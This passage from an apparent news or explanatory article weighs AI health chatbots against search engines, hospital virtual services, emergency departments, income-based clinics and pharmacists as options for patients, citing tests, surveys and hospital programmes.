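A patient without a doctor can turn to a search engine or a health website, which served people at least as well as a chatbot in the Oxford experiment. Wachter's reply to critics of chatbots, that "the alternative often is nothing, or the patient winging it", leaves out these options. Dale says people in rural areas may wonder whether their symptoms justify a long drive, and that they shouldn't rely on AI alone if delay would be risky. But they need to find out whether delay is risky, and Mount Sinai's test shows that ChatGPT Health could get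 this wrong.

Hospitals mainly offer these patients quicker access. Cedars-Sinai runs a 24-hour virtual service for non-emergencies, which could help the 42% of recent AI users in the Gallup survey who wanted advice outside business hours. Dale hopes health systems will connect chatbots to their own services, so that a patient can go from the chat to a virtual visit with someone who can prescribe a drug or order an X-ray. Hartford HealthCare, a hospital group in Connecticut, has begun offering its patients a chatbot called PatientGPT. In the Miami Herald, its staff report positive early feedback, but that doesn't show whether patients' health improves.

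A virtual visit costs money, and Dale and Cedars-Sinai say little about patients who can't pay. The first step still applies to them, because US emergency departments must assess anyone who comes in, whether or not they can pay. The hospital may bill them later. For less urgent problems, community health centres often charge according to income, and a pharmacist can answer some questions for free. A pharmacist could tell Weinstock whether her supplements contain iron, but she would probably still need a doctor to find out why her ferritin was high.
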